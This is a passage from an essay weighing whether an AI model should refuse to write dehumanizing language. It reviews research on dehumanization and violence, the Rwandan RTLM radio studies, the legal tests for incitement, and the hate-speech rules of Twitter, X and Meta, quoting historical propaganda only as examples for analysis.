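With every variable in standard deviations, the coefficient for dehumanization (*β*₁) was 0.30, and the coefficient for dislike (*β*₂) was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. If two people dislike a group equally, the one who considers it less human will tend to support more violence. However, the comparison somewhat understates the role of dislike, because most of the earlier studies measured only general coldness towards a group, and stronger feelings such as anger were more closely related to support for violence.

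To correct for this, the researchers surveyed 3,773 people in seven samples: Americans, Russians, Ukrainians, Israelis, Palestinians, and Hindus and Muslims in India. They asked about extreme acts, such as executing captured soldiers or killing everyone on the other side. They also measured hatred, disgust and the belief that the other group was immoral or stupid. Dehumanization still predicted support for violence in every sample, with coefficients from 0.14 among Hindus to 0.40 among Ukrainians.

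These surveys can't show which attitude came first. The Ukrainians answered almost two years into a full-scale invasion, and 71% of them rated Russians at 70 or below on a 0-to-100 scale of humanness. Many had probably come to see Russians this way because of the war.

The researchers asked 1,180 participants who had given low ratings whether they meant them literally, and 59% said they did, which weakens the claim that people who call others less than human never mean it. These participants supported violence more than those who meant their ratings metaphorically, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, even after the researchers controlled for dislike and the ratings themselves. But the other 41% did not mean their ratings literally, so dehumanizing words are an unreliable guide to what a speaker believes.

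In an experiment with 753 Americans, the researchers gave about half of them a news article and videos in which Russian soldiers expressed guilt about invading Ukraine. The others received nothing. People who saw the material supported Ukrainian war crimes against Russian soldiers less, by 0.59 points on a seven-point scale. They also dehumanized the soldiers less, which statistically explained more of the difference in support than any measure of dislike did. But the material may also have made the soldiers seem less dangerous, and the researchers did not measure perceived threat.

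None of these studies measured actual violence, and the experiment tested a remedy, not the effect of reading that a group is vermin. An experiment published in 1975 by Albert Bandura and colleagues, and described in the 2025 paper, came closer to testing that effect. Participants were more aggressive towards a group described as a "rotten, animalistic bunch" than towards one described neutrally. But the description contained two insults, so the aggression can't be attributed to "animalistic" alone. If "rotten" had most of the effect, a rule that banned only "animalistic" would miss the more harmful word.

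### Did radio cause killings in Rwanda?

The best evidence on whether dehumanizing language causes violence concerns the Rwandan radio station RTLM, which called Tutsi cockroaches and urged Hutu to kill them. Comparing places where people could and could not hear the station isn't enough to show that its broadcasts caused violence, because its owners may have put their transmitters where people were already hostile to Tutsi.

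Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to get around this problem. A hill between a village and a transmitter can block the signal, so two villages in the same district may have very different reception for reasons that have nothing to do with politics. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated what share of each village the signal reached and compared this with the number of residents whom local courts later prosecuted for genocide crimes. The model, for 1,065 villages, was:

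log(people prosecuted) = *β* × share of village with reception + controls + commune effect + error

The commune effect limits comparisons to villages in the same commune, a local district. The controls include altitude and distance from the transmitter. *β* was between 0.48 and 0.53. Because the outcome is a logarithm, a village with full reception had about 62% to 69% more people prosecuted than one with none.

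Reception of Radio Rwanda, the state station, had no such effect. It also broadcast some propaganda against Tutsi, but this was much less extreme. This suggests that the content of RTLM's broadcasts mattered, and that villages with good radio reception were not simply more violent. Courts may have missed killers where few witnesses survived, so prosecutions are an imperfect measure of participation, but a survey of household deaths gave similar results.

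Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that about 51,000 of the roughly 510,000 people prosecuted for the Rwandan genocide, or 10%, took part because of the radio station RTLM. The share was much larger for the militias, with about 22,000 of their 77,000 prosecuted members and accomplices taking part because of the station. Of those 22,000, 16,000 did so because of reception in neighbouring villages, not their own. By subtraction, the station accounts for only about 7% of the ordinary civilians prosecuted.

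Straus had reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, condensed from a 2007 article. Straus surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons and asked whether radio had led them to take part in the genocide. About 85% of those who answered said no, and nobody named radio as their main reason. Most had joined after someone approached them in person, usually a local official or a group of violent men. Perpetrators may lie or misremember, but radio would have been a convenient excuse, which makes it more telling that so few blamed it.

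Straus also noted that most of the killing took place in April, while most of the inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May or later. But only four of the 34 available transcripts are from the first month of the genocide, so the worst early broadcasts may be missing. Straus's doubts about the station's range relied partly on a technician's testimony that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was the weaker of two, but Yanagizawa-Drott's government data list it as the main one, with ten times the power of the one in Kigali.

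The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Straus did not claim that radio had no effect. The perpetrators who said it had incited them committed more violence than the others and were more likely to have led attacks, although they may have been extremists before they tuned in. If RTLM mainly encouraged militia leaders, who then recruited from house to house, one would expect it to have a measurable effect on villages even though most killers said that radio had not influenced them. Yanagizawa-Drott interprets the results in much the same way.

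Gordon Danning has reanalysed the village data and is less convinced. In FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, he argues that reception is a poor measure of listening. Rwandans often listen in groups, and many farm on slopes where the signal is better than in the valleys. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop and then told others what he had heard. Danning also found that removing reception from the model barely changed how well it predicted violence.

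Danning's objection about listening is reasonable, but this kind of error would usually make an effect harder to detect, not create a false one. However, the estimate for neighbouring villages could be too high if the figures for a village's own reception were wrong. The result on prediction is less damaging than it sounds, because a real cause can still explain little of the difference between villages, especially if it accounts for only a tenth of the violence.

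The more important limitation is that RTLM did much more than dehumanize. According to an analysis of recorded broadcasts that Yanagizawa-Drott cites, the most common inflammatory statements were about atrocities by Tutsi rebels, Tutsi conspiracies and the rebels' desire for power over the Hutu. The station also told listeners that the government wouldn't punish them for killing Tutsi, and that Hutu who refused to take part were accomplices of the enemy. The word "cockroaches" was one part of this propaganda, and comparing villages can't separate its effect from the rest.

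The results also don't show what similar broadcasts would do in a peaceful country. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* notes that the comparison cannot disprove Straus's claim that such messages matter only within a wider context of violence. Evidence from Germany suggests that the audience matters too. In an essay for the US Social Science Research Council, the sociologist Aliza Luft describes research finding that Nazi radio increased hostile acts against Jews where antisemitism had historically been strong, but reduced them where it had been weak.

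### The sceptics' case

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that people can be cruel because they see their victims as human, which reverses the usual account. His example is European football fans who make monkey noises at African players. The fans know the players are human, and the taunt is meant to hurt because no one wants to be seen as an animal. The philosopher Kate Manne makes a similar argument about people who degrade their victims, and Johannes Lang applies it to the Nazi camps. *Challenging the concept of dehumanization*, a DIIS summary of Lang's work, disputes the assumption that most killers need to see their victims as subhuman.

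The psychologist Harriet Over has set out seven challenges to the theory that dehumanization promotes violence. One is that propagandists also accuse their victims of things only humans can do, such as crime and treason. Another concerns what animal insults communicate. In *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability*, Florence Enock and Over found that people who heard a group described with such insults attributed unpleasant but human traits to it, such as corruption and arrogance. As the title suggests, they think the insults are harmful, but they dispute the usual explanation of the harm.

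In experiments published in 2017, Tage Rai and colleagues found that dehumanization increased people's willingness to commit instrumental violence but not moral violence. Instrumental violence is a means to something else, as when a robber kills a witness. Moral violence is meant to punish people the attacker thinks deserve it, and it works as punishment only if the victims understand why they are suffering.

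Atrocities often involve both. Some Rwandan killers admitted they cared mainly about the cattle and sheet metal they could loot, while RTLM told them they were defending themselves against a guilty enemy. The killing of Henry Smith in Paris, Texas, in 1893 is harder for either side to explain. More than 10,000 people gathered to watch a mob torture and burn Smith, an intellectually disabled black man whom it accused of raping and murdering a child. The mob clearly meant to punish him, but newspapers called him a "brute" and a "monster", words that white Americans of the time regularly used for black men who were not accused of anything.

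Luft objects that people more often come to dehumanize their victims after they start killing than before. Many killers vomited, shook or had nightmares at first, then found killing easier as they went on and began to see their victims differently. Propaganda that presents the killing as right can help them get over their initial horror, but it isn't necessarily why they began.

People who live through the same propaganda also behave very differently. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of Action at the Micro Level of Genocide* (Luft, 2015) is about Rwandans who killed, stopped killing or saved people, sometimes the same person at different times. Luft (2014) describes a militiaman who had already killed Tutsi that day when he saw a soldier about to shoot a Tutsi girl he knew. He said there was no point in killing her, and paid the soldier to leave. The militiaman had very likely heard Tutsi called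 cockroaches many times, but he still treated this girl as a person, on the same day he had killed other Tutsi.

### How defenders of the theory reply

In the essay for Cardiff University, David Livingstone Smith agrees that dehumanizing language is often only a way of insulting people. But he argues that people can sincerely believe others are subhuman, despite what they see, if they trust the authorities who say so. Just as we believe physicists who say that a solid floor is mostly empty space, many Germans believed Nazi scientists who said that Jews only looked human.

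Johannes Steizinger's *The Significance of Dehumanization* makes a related argument about ideology. It examines the racial doctrine of the Nazi ideologist Alfred Rosenberg, which combined biological claims with cultural and metaphysical ones. A Nazi could therefore accept that Jews belonged to the human species and still deny that they were human in the sense that mattered. This answers the argument from humiliation fairly well, because a guard who humiliates a prisoner may recognize the prisoner's feelings but not the prisoner's moral worth. It answers Luft less well, because it shows that the ideology existed and had psychological effects, but not that individual killers adopted it before they killed.

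Landry and colleagues add that the two sides often mean different things by dehumanization. Sceptics usually mean failing to recognize that someone has thoughts and feelings. The 2025 paper is about openly describing a group as less than human, which people can do while believing that its members are intelligent and wicked. If people see a group as depraved by nature and incapable of change, killing its members may even seem like a moral duty.

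Enock and Over think calling people rats makes them seem corrupt, while Landry thinks it makes them seem less than human. Either way, an assistant has a reason not to write it. The sceptics' arguments matter more for deciding what a refusal rule should cover. If the danger comes from making a group seem contemptible, then accusing it of treason could be just as dangerous as comparing it to vermin, and a rule against dehumanizing language would not cover the accusation.

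### How much does a refusal rule need?

A rule against dehumanizing language can be justified even if such language is neither necessary nor sufficient for violence. Drunk driving is worth forbidding because it raises the risk of a crash, even though people can drive drunk without crashing and most fatal crashes may involve sober drivers. The question is therefore whether violence is more likely when people use dehumanizing language than when they don't, and by how much.

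Like Benesch's examples, studies of atrocities can't answer that, because they leave out the cases in which no violence followed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers examined 1,000 cases of one country in one year, that 10 ended in mass violence, and that leaders had used dehumanizing language in 9 of those 10. The result depends on the 990 peaceful cases:

| Peaceful cases with dehumanizing language | Risk of violence with it | Risk of violence without it |
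|---|---|---|
| 300 of 990 | 9 in 309, or 2.9% | 1 in 691, or 0.1% |
| 800 of 990 | 9 in 809, or 1.1% | 1 in 191, or 0.5% |

Dehumanizing language multiplies the risk of violence by about twenty in the top row but only doubles it in the bottom row, although both rows have the same record of atrocities. In each, at least 97% of cases of dehumanizing language are not followed by violence.

None of the studies above counts the cases in which dehumanizing language was not followed by violence. There is some reason to think there are many. Human Rights Research Center's *Splitting Hairs to Prevent Genocide* (2022) warns that dehumanizing rhetoric is now so common that it has become a less precise sign of approaching genocide. The general point is sound, though its example of celebrities called "robots" after too much Botox is rather weak, since nobody expects violence against them. A count limited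 to leaders who compare ethnic or religious groups to vermin would be much more useful.

The evidence gives a company a modest reason to refuse requests for dehumanizing language. People who openly dehumanize a group are more willing to support violence against it, and propaganda that included such language increased killing in at least one country that was already at war. These findings justify treating the language as a warning sign, but they don't show that a leaflet an assistant refused to write would have led to an attack.

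A weak warning sign can still justify a rule if false alarms do little harm. An essay in favour of deportation loses no argument when an assistant declines to call migrants vermin, because the comparison isn't a reason to deport anyone. Refusing would hinder a novelist or a historian more, which is why the exemptions for fiction and quotation matter.

### Are claims of threat a better predictor?

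Some researchers think dehumanization is the wrong warning sign. They prefer "toxification", which means presenting a group as a poison that will destroy society unless people remove it. On this view, "cockroach" is alarming less as an insult than as a claim that the group is dangerous and must be removed. A rule against dehumanization treats that claim the same as calling a group stupid animals. A rule against toxification would separate them, because calling a group stupid animals gives readers no urgent reason to kill anyone.

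Several findings fit this idea. The most common inflammatory statements on RTLM were allegations about what Tutsi rebels had done or were planning, and Rwandan perpetrators told Straus that wartime fear was among their motives. *The (moral) language of hate* lists other ways propaganda can increase support for violence without calling anyone an animal, such as recalling old conflicts, portraying one's own group as victims and promoting revenge.

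But this evidence does not show that threat is the better predictor. In Nazi propaganda, words about threat were more common after the Holocaust began than before, so they may have accompanied the killing or helped justify it. The 2025 surveys measured dehumanization and many kinds of dislike but not fear of attack, so some of the apparent effect of dehumanization may be due to fear. To separate their effects, a study would have to measure both in the same people or vary both in the same texts.

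Even if claims of threat turned out to predict violence better than dehumanizing language does, they would be a poor basis for refusals, because true warnings can look the same as false ones. An assistant that refused to write either would fail people who are the targets of violence.

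## When does speech count as incitement to violence?

A ban on incitement covers urging people to attack, not warning them of danger, so in principle it allows true warnings. Courts have tried for decades to define urging, and their tests differ in which harms count, how soon the harm must follow and what the speaker must intend. These tests are meant to decide whom a state may punish, so a company could reasonably refuse some speech that they allow.

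### The American test

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader and held that the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. A prosecutor has to show intent, imminence and likelihood. This test protects someone who writes that "one day we'll have to drive them all out," however sincerely they mean it, because "one day" is not imminent.

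In John Stuart Mill's classic example, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but nobody may say so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Benesch's 2008 article *Vile Crime or Inalienable Right* describes a Rwandan equivalent. On April 19, 1994, Jean-Paul Akayesu, the mayor of Taba, urged more than 100 people standing near the corpse of a young Hutu militiaman to unite against the "sole enemy". Hundreds of Tutsi died in Taba over the following days. Benesch thinks American prosecutors could charge someone for a similar speech without violating the First Amendment.

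An assistant that copied the imminence requirement would refuse very little, because someone has to print or post a leaflet before anyone can act on it.

### The UN treaty and the Rabat factors

Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is broader, because it covers advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination or hostility as well as violence. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) defines these terms in its *One-pager on “incitement to hatred”* (2022). Advocacy requires an intention to promote hatred publicly, and incitement means statements that create an imminent risk of one of the three harms. Hostility, like hatred, is an intense and irrational emotion such as enmity or detestation. Speech could therefore meet the definition by making an audience detest a group, even if nobody is likely to attack that group.

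The treaty covers fewer targets than the American test, *Brandenburg*, which applies whoever the target is. Article 20(2) is limited to nationality, race and religion, so a call to attack gay or disabled people falls outside it.

Experts adopted the Rabat Plan of Action in Morocco in October 2012. As OHCHR explains its six factors, speech is a crime only if it satisfies all of them:

1. Context: the social and political conditions at the time, which may bear on both intent and causation.
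2. Speaker: the person's standing with the audience they are addressing.
3. Intent: negligence and recklessness are not enough, and neither is merely circulating material.
4. Content and form: how provocative and direct the speech is, and what kind of arguments it uses.
5. Extent: how public the speech is, how far and how often it spreads, and whether the audience has the means to act on it.
6. Likelihood, including imminence: a reasonable probability that the speech will lead to action against the group, through a fairly direct causal link.

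Only the fourth factor is mostly visible in a text.

The Council of Europe's *Toolkit for analysing a case of hate speech*, which gives only its author's views, turns the six factors into a checklist. When evaluators rank a speaker's probable aims by severity, "limiting the rights" of a group comes just below a call to violence. They also have to decide whether the target is a vulnerable group. Roma people would count, but owners of large businesses, a minority that holds power, would not. This makes some sense for judging danger, since a group with few defenders is easier to attack. But an assistant that used the checklist would have to decide which groups hold power before it could decide what to refuse, and that is one of the main disagreements between left and right.

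### Incitement to genocide

The 1948 Genocide Convention makes "direct and public incitement to commit genocide" punishable but doesn't define the phrase. Courts require the speaker to intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The speech can be a crime even if nobody acts on it.

The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) notes that the first draft of the Genocide Convention also covered propaganda that made genocide seem necessary, legitimate or excusable. The drafters dropped that provision and twice voted down Soviet proposals to ban hate propaganda.

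Benesch saw two problems with the definition that remained. First, it covered speech that would not lead to genocide. Someone who shouted the worst lines of Léon Mugesera's 1992 speech in Times Square, sincerely hoping to start a genocide, would meet the definition because the speech would be direct, public and intentional. Second, the law did not specify how long a gap between speech and genocide would be too long. Mugesera spoke 17 months before the Rwandan genocide began.

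Benesch's solution was a "reasonably possible consequences" test. A speech is incitement to genocide if there is a reasonable possibility, at the time and place it is given, that it will lead to genocide. The test doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, so courts need no time limit. Benesch deliberately set the threshold below the American standard of likelihood because genocide is so terrible that even a small risk is unacceptable. For example, a 1% chance of a genocide that kills 500,000 people amounts, on average, to 5,000 deaths.

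To judge whether genocide was reasonably possible, a court would consider six questions:

1. Did the audience understand the speech as a call to genocide?
2. Did the speaker have influence over the audience, and could the audience carry out a genocide?
3. Had the target group recently suffered violence?
4. Had opposing views become unavailable or unsafe to express?
5. Did the speaker describe the group as subhuman or accuse it of plotting genocide?
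6. Had the audience heard similar messages before?

Benesch wanted courts to convict only if the answer to all six questions was yes. Mugesera was guilty by this standard. Prominent campaigners wanted Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, indicted for his remarks about Israel, but he was not guilty by the same standard, partly because Iranian civilians had no means of destroying Israel's population.

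Other lawyers were not sure how much the test would add. One reply, Opinio Juris' *Defining Incitement to Genocide* (2008), argued that existing cases already supplied a four-part test that would protect a "mere racist" from conviction. In another reply with the same title, Drumbl (2008) thought the proposal would take the law "some of the way" towards prevention. A court must also answer yes to all six questions, so the test can't reach the first hateful speeches in a country with a free press and no recent massacres, although those speeches may help create the conditions for later ones.

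### The Rwandan media trial

The ICTR's best-known speech case tested how far back in time the law on incitement applies. Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza had helped found the radio station RTLM, and Hassan Ngeze edited the newspaper *Kangura*. In December 2003 the trial judges convicted all three of incitement to genocide, among other crimes. Benesch agreed with the verdict but not the reasoning. For example, the judges noted that *Kangura* had portrayed Tutsi as "devious and aggressive" but did not explain whether that was incitement.

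In November 2007, the ICTR's appeals judges held that hate speech alone is not incitement to genocide, because incitement must be a direct appeal, not a vague suggestion. But a direct appeal can be implicit. Judges should consider what the words meant to their intended audience, even if outsiders would find them ambiguous. If people then committed genocide, that can help show how they understood the speech, though it can't be the only evidence of the speaker's purpose. If the words remain ambiguous in context, the court can't convict.

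Under that last rule, the judges found that none of the individual RTLM broadcasts they reviewed from before the genocide was incitement to genocide, according to Benesch. They were not convinced that a call to genocide was the "only reasonable interpretation" of one broadcast from March 16, 1994, about three weeks before the killing began.

Benesch objects that the court should have looked at what listeners understood rather than what the words could have meant. She has a good point, since people use coded language because it has an innocent reading. But the judges were applying the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court of Canada needed only a balance of probabilities when it ruled against Mugesera, because it was hearing a deportation case. An assistant's refusal doesn't send anyone to prison, so the assistant doesn't have to give users the benefit of every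 doubt. But if it refused whenever a violent reading was possible, it would refuse a lot of innocent writing.

The appeals judges excluded speech from before 1994 for a different reason. The trial judges had treated incitement as a crime that continues until the genocide is complete, which let them count broadcasts from July 1993 onwards. The appeals judges held that the crime is complete as soon as someone speaks or publishes, and that the Tribunal could convict people only for what they did in 1994. They therefore reversed findings of guilt based on earlier issues of *Kangura*, as the ICTR's *Summary of Judgement* (2007) explains, but they did not find those issues harmless. JURIST's *ICTR reduces sentences of Rwanda media executives who encouraged genocide* (2007) reports that Nahimana's sentence fell from life to 30 years, Ngeze's from life to 35, and Barayagwiza's from 35 to 32.

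The Tribunal followed the same pattern in the later case of the pop star Simon Bikindi. He had told a rally in 1993 to kill Tutsi, and the Tribunal found that broadcasts of his songs had amplified the genocide. But it convicted him only of announcing from a vehicle, in late June 1994, that Hutu should quickly exterminate "the remaining ones". Benesch (2009), in *The New Law of Incitement to Genocide*, calls this the "easy case" and points out that most of the victims were already dead. The speech that most clearly counted as incitement therefore came too late for the law to prevent much of the killing.

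### Four requests

Suppose users ask an assistant for a slogan praising a past attack, a call to deport an ethnic group by force, an argument for war, and an argument for executing a class of offenders. The table shows whether each text would be incitement if someone published it.

| Request | *Brandenburg* | Article 20(2) with the Rabat factors | Incitement to genocide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a past attack | Usually no | Only if it is likely to cause another | Only if listeners hear a call to continue |
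| Forced deportation of an ethnic group | Only if it urges a crime now | Possibly, as discrimination or violence | Only if "deport" means "kill" |
| War | No | Usually no | No, if the target is a state |
| Death penalty for a class of offenders | No | No, unless race, nationality or religion defines the class | Usually no |

Praise is usually for something already done, so it rarely meets a test based on what will happen next. One exception is a speech by Eliézer Niyitegeka, Rwanda's information minister, who thanked a crowd of about 5,000 people for "good work" on May 13, 1994. The Tribunal found that he meant that day's killings, and in the same speech he organized the next day's. A company that wants to refuse a T-shirt slogan praising an attack from years ago needs a separate rule against glorifying violence, and has to decide which violence the rule covers. Many people who would never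 celebrate a modern terrorist admire John Brown, who led an armed raid in 1859 to start a slave revolt.

Whether a call for deportation counts as incitement to violence depends on who would carry it out and how. A post that tells neighbours to drive out Croat families tonight urges a crime. A petition for a law expelling them does not meet the American test. But it calls for discrimination, and it could meet the treaty's test if it stirs up hatred and is likely to work. UN prosecutors used a different charge, instigating persecution, against the Serbian politician Vojislav Seselj, partly for speeches demanding the expulsion of Croats from parts of Vojvodina.

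The Nuremberg judges acquitted Hans Fritzsche, a Nazi radio official, finding that his war propaganda aimed to rouse support for Hitler and the German war effort, not to incite atrocities. A separate paragraph of the UN treaty, Article 20(1), requires states to prohibit "propaganda for war". The UN's Human Rights Committee interprets this as covering wars of aggression but not self-defence.

Arguments for the death penalty are ordinary politics in many countries. Mugesera's speech included a demand that Rwanda's prime minister be sentenced to death, and Canada's Federal Court of Appeal said he was entitled to that opinion. But propagandists can also use the language of punishment to call for killing people because of the group they belong to. In 1939 Julius Streicher, the editor of *Der Stürmer*, demanded "death sentence and execution" for the Jews of Russia, as if they were all murderers,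 but he wanted them killed for being Jews and not for a crime that a court could try.

### Lawful violence by the state

Three of the four requests may call for violence that a government would carry out legally. *Brandenburg* largely avoids this issue because it covers only "lawless" action. A company rule that forbids calls for violence has no such limit and, taken literally, would stop an assistant from writing a speech for air strikes or capital punishment. In the United States, conservatives support the death penalty more than liberals do, so the rule would burden conservatives more even if the assistant applied it evenly.

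An exception for lawful violence would solve that problem but create a worse one. As Benesch points out, state employees have carried out most genocides, and incitement to genocide usually serves the state. An exception for anything a government approves would therefore protect some of the most dangerous speech. It would also favour governments over their opponents, since an assistant could write a junta's case for bombing rebel towns but not the rebels' case for fighting back.

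International law offers a less partial standard, but applying it would still require political judgments. If an assistant may argue only for wars of self-defence, it has to decide whether a war is defensive before it writes the essay, and that is often the question the essay is about. An assistant that thought the 2003 invasion of Iraq was illegal would have refused to help supporters argue for it.

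The judges in the media trial thought that ethnic speech supporting a government and the majority population deserved closer scrutiny, because minorities may lack equal means of defending themselves. The appeals judges had "a certain difficulty" with this. They thought a speaker's affiliation could help show what a speech meant, but the issue was still whether the speech directly incited genocide. The appeals judges' approach is the better model for an assistant that is supposed to treat both sides alike.

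A workable rule would depend on the target of the violence and the reason for it, not on who would carry it out. The assistant would refuse to write calls for a mob or an army to kill or forcibly expel people because of their ethnicity or religion. It would still argue for fighting an enemy's forces, executing convicted murderers or deporting people who are in a country unlawfully. This rule isn't completely neutral. Some countries punish leaving Islam with death, and a user who wanted help arguing for such a law would be refused because of the position itself. But the rule would affect far fewer mainstream arguments than a ban on advocating any violence would.

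### What a ban on incitement misses

Even with the problem of state violence settled, a ban on incitement would miss most of the speech that Benesch wanted to identify early. For example, a leaflet can call migrants vermin without urging anyone to act. The Dangerous Speech Project warns that coded and ambiguous speech cannot be "safely disregarded" just because violence is still months or years away. This gap is the main reason for adding a rule against dehumanizing language.

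The addition gives dehumanization a larger role than it had in the 2008 test, where it was part of one of six questions. Benesch noted that ordinary hate speech also often compares people to animals or insects. In a refusal rule, dehumanization would be enough by itself, so the rule would cover much more speech than any of these crimes does. That breadth is easier to justify when the penalty is losing a draft rather than going to prison.

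The two rules together would still miss some dangerous speech, such as Mugesera's remark about sending an opponent to Ethiopia by river.

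## What happened when social media companies banned dehumanizing speech?

Twitter faced the problem of coded speech when it banned dehumanizing language in 2019, though it spent more time deciding which groups to protect. Meta already had a similar ban, which it narrowed in January 2025. Both rules covered posts that other people could read, so they are imperfect models for an assistant's refusals, but they show how public debate can change such a rule.

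### Twitter's 2018 draft

On September 25, 2018, Twitter published a draft rule against dehumanizing speech and asked for comments. Twitter wanted to close a gap in its existing policy, which dealt mainly with abuse aimed at particular people. A user who called every member of a religion vermin, without naming anyone, might not break that policy. Twitter cited the work of Benesch and Kelman on the link between dehumanization and violence.

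The draft said, "You may not dehumanize anyone based on membership in an identifiable group." Its definition of dehumanization followed Haslam's two forms, with the examples of comparing a group to animals or viruses and reducing a group to a tool for some other purpose. An "identifiable group" could be one defined by race, religion or disability, but also by occupation, political beliefs, location or social practices. Taken literally, the rule would have barred users from calling neo-Nazis vermin.

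Benesch called dehumanization "challenging to define precisely" in remarks quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Twitter Releases New Policy on 'Dehumanizing Speech'*.

### What people objected to

In two weeks, Twitter received more than 8,000 responses from over 30 countries. Many respondents thought "identifiable group" was too broad, according to Twitter's *Updating our rules against hateful conduct* (2019). They wanted to keep using dehumanizing language about political groups, hate groups and others they did not consider marginalized. Some also wanted to call their fans and friends "kittens" or "monsters". Others asked for clearer wording with examples, or doubted that Twitter could enforce the rule consistently.

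The complaint about kittens is fairly easy to address, because a moderator who considers the context will see that the word isn't an insult. The complaint about hate groups is harder to address, because people who want to call neo-Nazis vermin know that the word is dehumanizing and think neo-Nazis deserve it. A better definition of dehumanization wouldn't satisfy them, because they disagree with the company about whom to protect.

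ARTICLE 19 accepted that dehumanizing speech could do harm but thought Twitter's draft would restrict more speech than international standards allow. It objected that the draft lacked a strict definition and did not grade speech by severity. It wanted the company to separate speech that states must prohibit, such as incitement, from speech that they may restrict and from lawful speech that is merely intolerant. It thought this last kind deserved a critical reply but not a ban. It also asked for case studies, because users could not tell from a two-sentence definition how moderators would apply it.

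ARTICLE 19 also noted that the draft defined dehumanization as "language", which left it unclear whether the rule covered memes and videos. UN investigators in Myanmar had found that cartoons and memes often accompanied hateful posts and amplified them. The same question arises for assistants that generate images.

The libertarian magazine Reason (2018) warned that politicians as well as ordinary users would use the rule to demand that Twitter take down speech they disliked.

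### From one protected group to many

On July 9, 2019, Twitter adopted a much narrower rule that banned dehumanizing language only on the basis of religion. One of its examples of a forbidden tweet called a religious group viruses that were making the country sick, according to The Week's *Twitter says it's banning language that dehumanizes religious groups*. Twitter would remove such tweets when users reported them. People who had posted them before the rule took effect would have to delete them but would not lose their accounts for it.

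Twitter said it had to settle several questions before it could protect other groups. One was how to let members of marginalized groups reclaim insulting terms among themselves. Another was whether to treat an attack as more severe if the target had historically been marginalized. Doing so would matter a great deal for political fairness, because Twitter could then penalize the same sentence more heavily when it was about Muslims than when it was about Christians.

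Twitter extended the rule in stages. By October 2020, its *Hateful conduct policy* (2020) also banned dehumanizing people for their age, disability or serious disease. Twitter added race, ethnicity and national origin that December. For nearly 17 months before that, the rule had covered religion but not race, so it did not ban calling black people apes, although other parts of the hate policy could apply. In December 2021, Twitter (2019) updated its original announcement to extend the ban to all its protected categories, including caste, gender identity and sexual orientation.

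Political beliefs and occupation never returned, so the rule still left party supporters and journalists unprotected.

### Kittens and parasites

The Dangerous Speech Project called Twitter's 2019 rule a step in the right direction but thought it was too literal. Judging by Twitter's examples, a tweet broke the rule only if it explicitly compared people to an animal or an object. The Project's counterexample was a campaign speech by the Polish politician Jaroslaw Kaczynski. He said that refugees from the Middle East were bringing "very dangerous diseases long absent from Europe" and carried parasites that might be harmless to them but dangerous to Poles. Kaczynski could claim that he was only discussing health risks, but the Project thought his listeners would take him to mean that the refugees themselves were the disease.

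A literal rule would therefore miss Kaczynski's speech but could flag harmless uses of "kittens". To avoid both mistakes, the Project proposed judging a tweet's likely effect on its audience as well as its literal content. It conceded that this is difficult for moderators who have to decide quickly, and harder still for software. It also warned against a vague rule that used "dehumanization" to cover every kind of harmful speech.

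Judging speech by its effects would probably classify Kaczynski's remarks as hate speech, but it could also classify a health official's report on tuberculosis among new arrivals that way, especially if the audience was already hostile to them. Kaczynski's remarks make sense as a claim about infection, without any comparison between people and germs. Under a rule that counts an implied comparison only when the text makes little sense without it, an assistant would not refuse to write the remarks on the grounds that they were hate speech. It could still object that the medical claim was unsupported, a reason that applies equally to claims about any group.

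### The rule on X

Since Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X, its enforcement has changed more than its rules. A 2024 analysis cited in *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) found that X's definitions of forbidden content had stayed largely the same while its penalties had become milder. The main exception was the ban on misgendering transgender people, which X dropped in April 2023. Suspensions for hateful conduct fell from 104,565 in the first half of 2022 to 2,326 in the second half of 2024. X prefers to limit the reach of hateful posts, and said in 2023 that posts it had labelled under its hateful conduct policy reached 81% fewer people.

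As of July 2026, the summary of X's rules forbids attacking people on the basis of race, religion, gender identity and similar traits, but doesn't mention dehumanization. X may still ban dehumanizing speech, because the details are in a longer policy. Advocate Channel reported that this policy still prohibited dehumanizing comments in 2023.

Such comments are still easy to find on X. *X’s Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026), by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, describes 464 posts that American accounts published between January and September 2026. 194 called Muslims vermin, cockroaches, a cancer or something similar, and 270 called for people to burn mosques or kill Muslims. The researchers found all of them by typing obvious words into X's search box. In an earlier test by the same group, X had removed 11 of 30 reported posts by March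 9, according to Middle East Eye.

A search like this shows that X misses even some literal comparisons, which are the easiest to detect, but it can't show what share of such posts the company removes, because it finds only those left up. An assistant has an advantage here because it reads every request before it writes anything.

### What Meta changed in January 2025

Meta's rule was more detailed than Twitter's and listed comparisons that moderators should treat as dehumanizing. The company shortened the list on January 7, 2025. The table compares the old and new versions of Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy. On all these points, the text in late November 2026 matched the January 2025 version.

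| Comparison | Old rule | Rule since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Insects, rats and other animals | Dehumanizing | Dehumanizing |
| Bacteria, viruses and microbes | Dehumanizing | Dehumanizing |
| Savages, devils and monsters | Dehumanizing | Dehumanizing |
| Cancer and other diseases | Dehumanizing | Not listed |
| Filth | Dehumanizing | An insult ("dirtiness") |
| Black people as farm equipment | Dehumanizing | A harmful stereotype |
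| Women as household objects or property | Dehumanizing | Not listed |
| Transgender or non-binary people as "it" | Dehumanizing | Not listed |

The new list keeps most of what Haslam would call animalistic dehumanization, but drops cancer along with most of the comparisons with objects.

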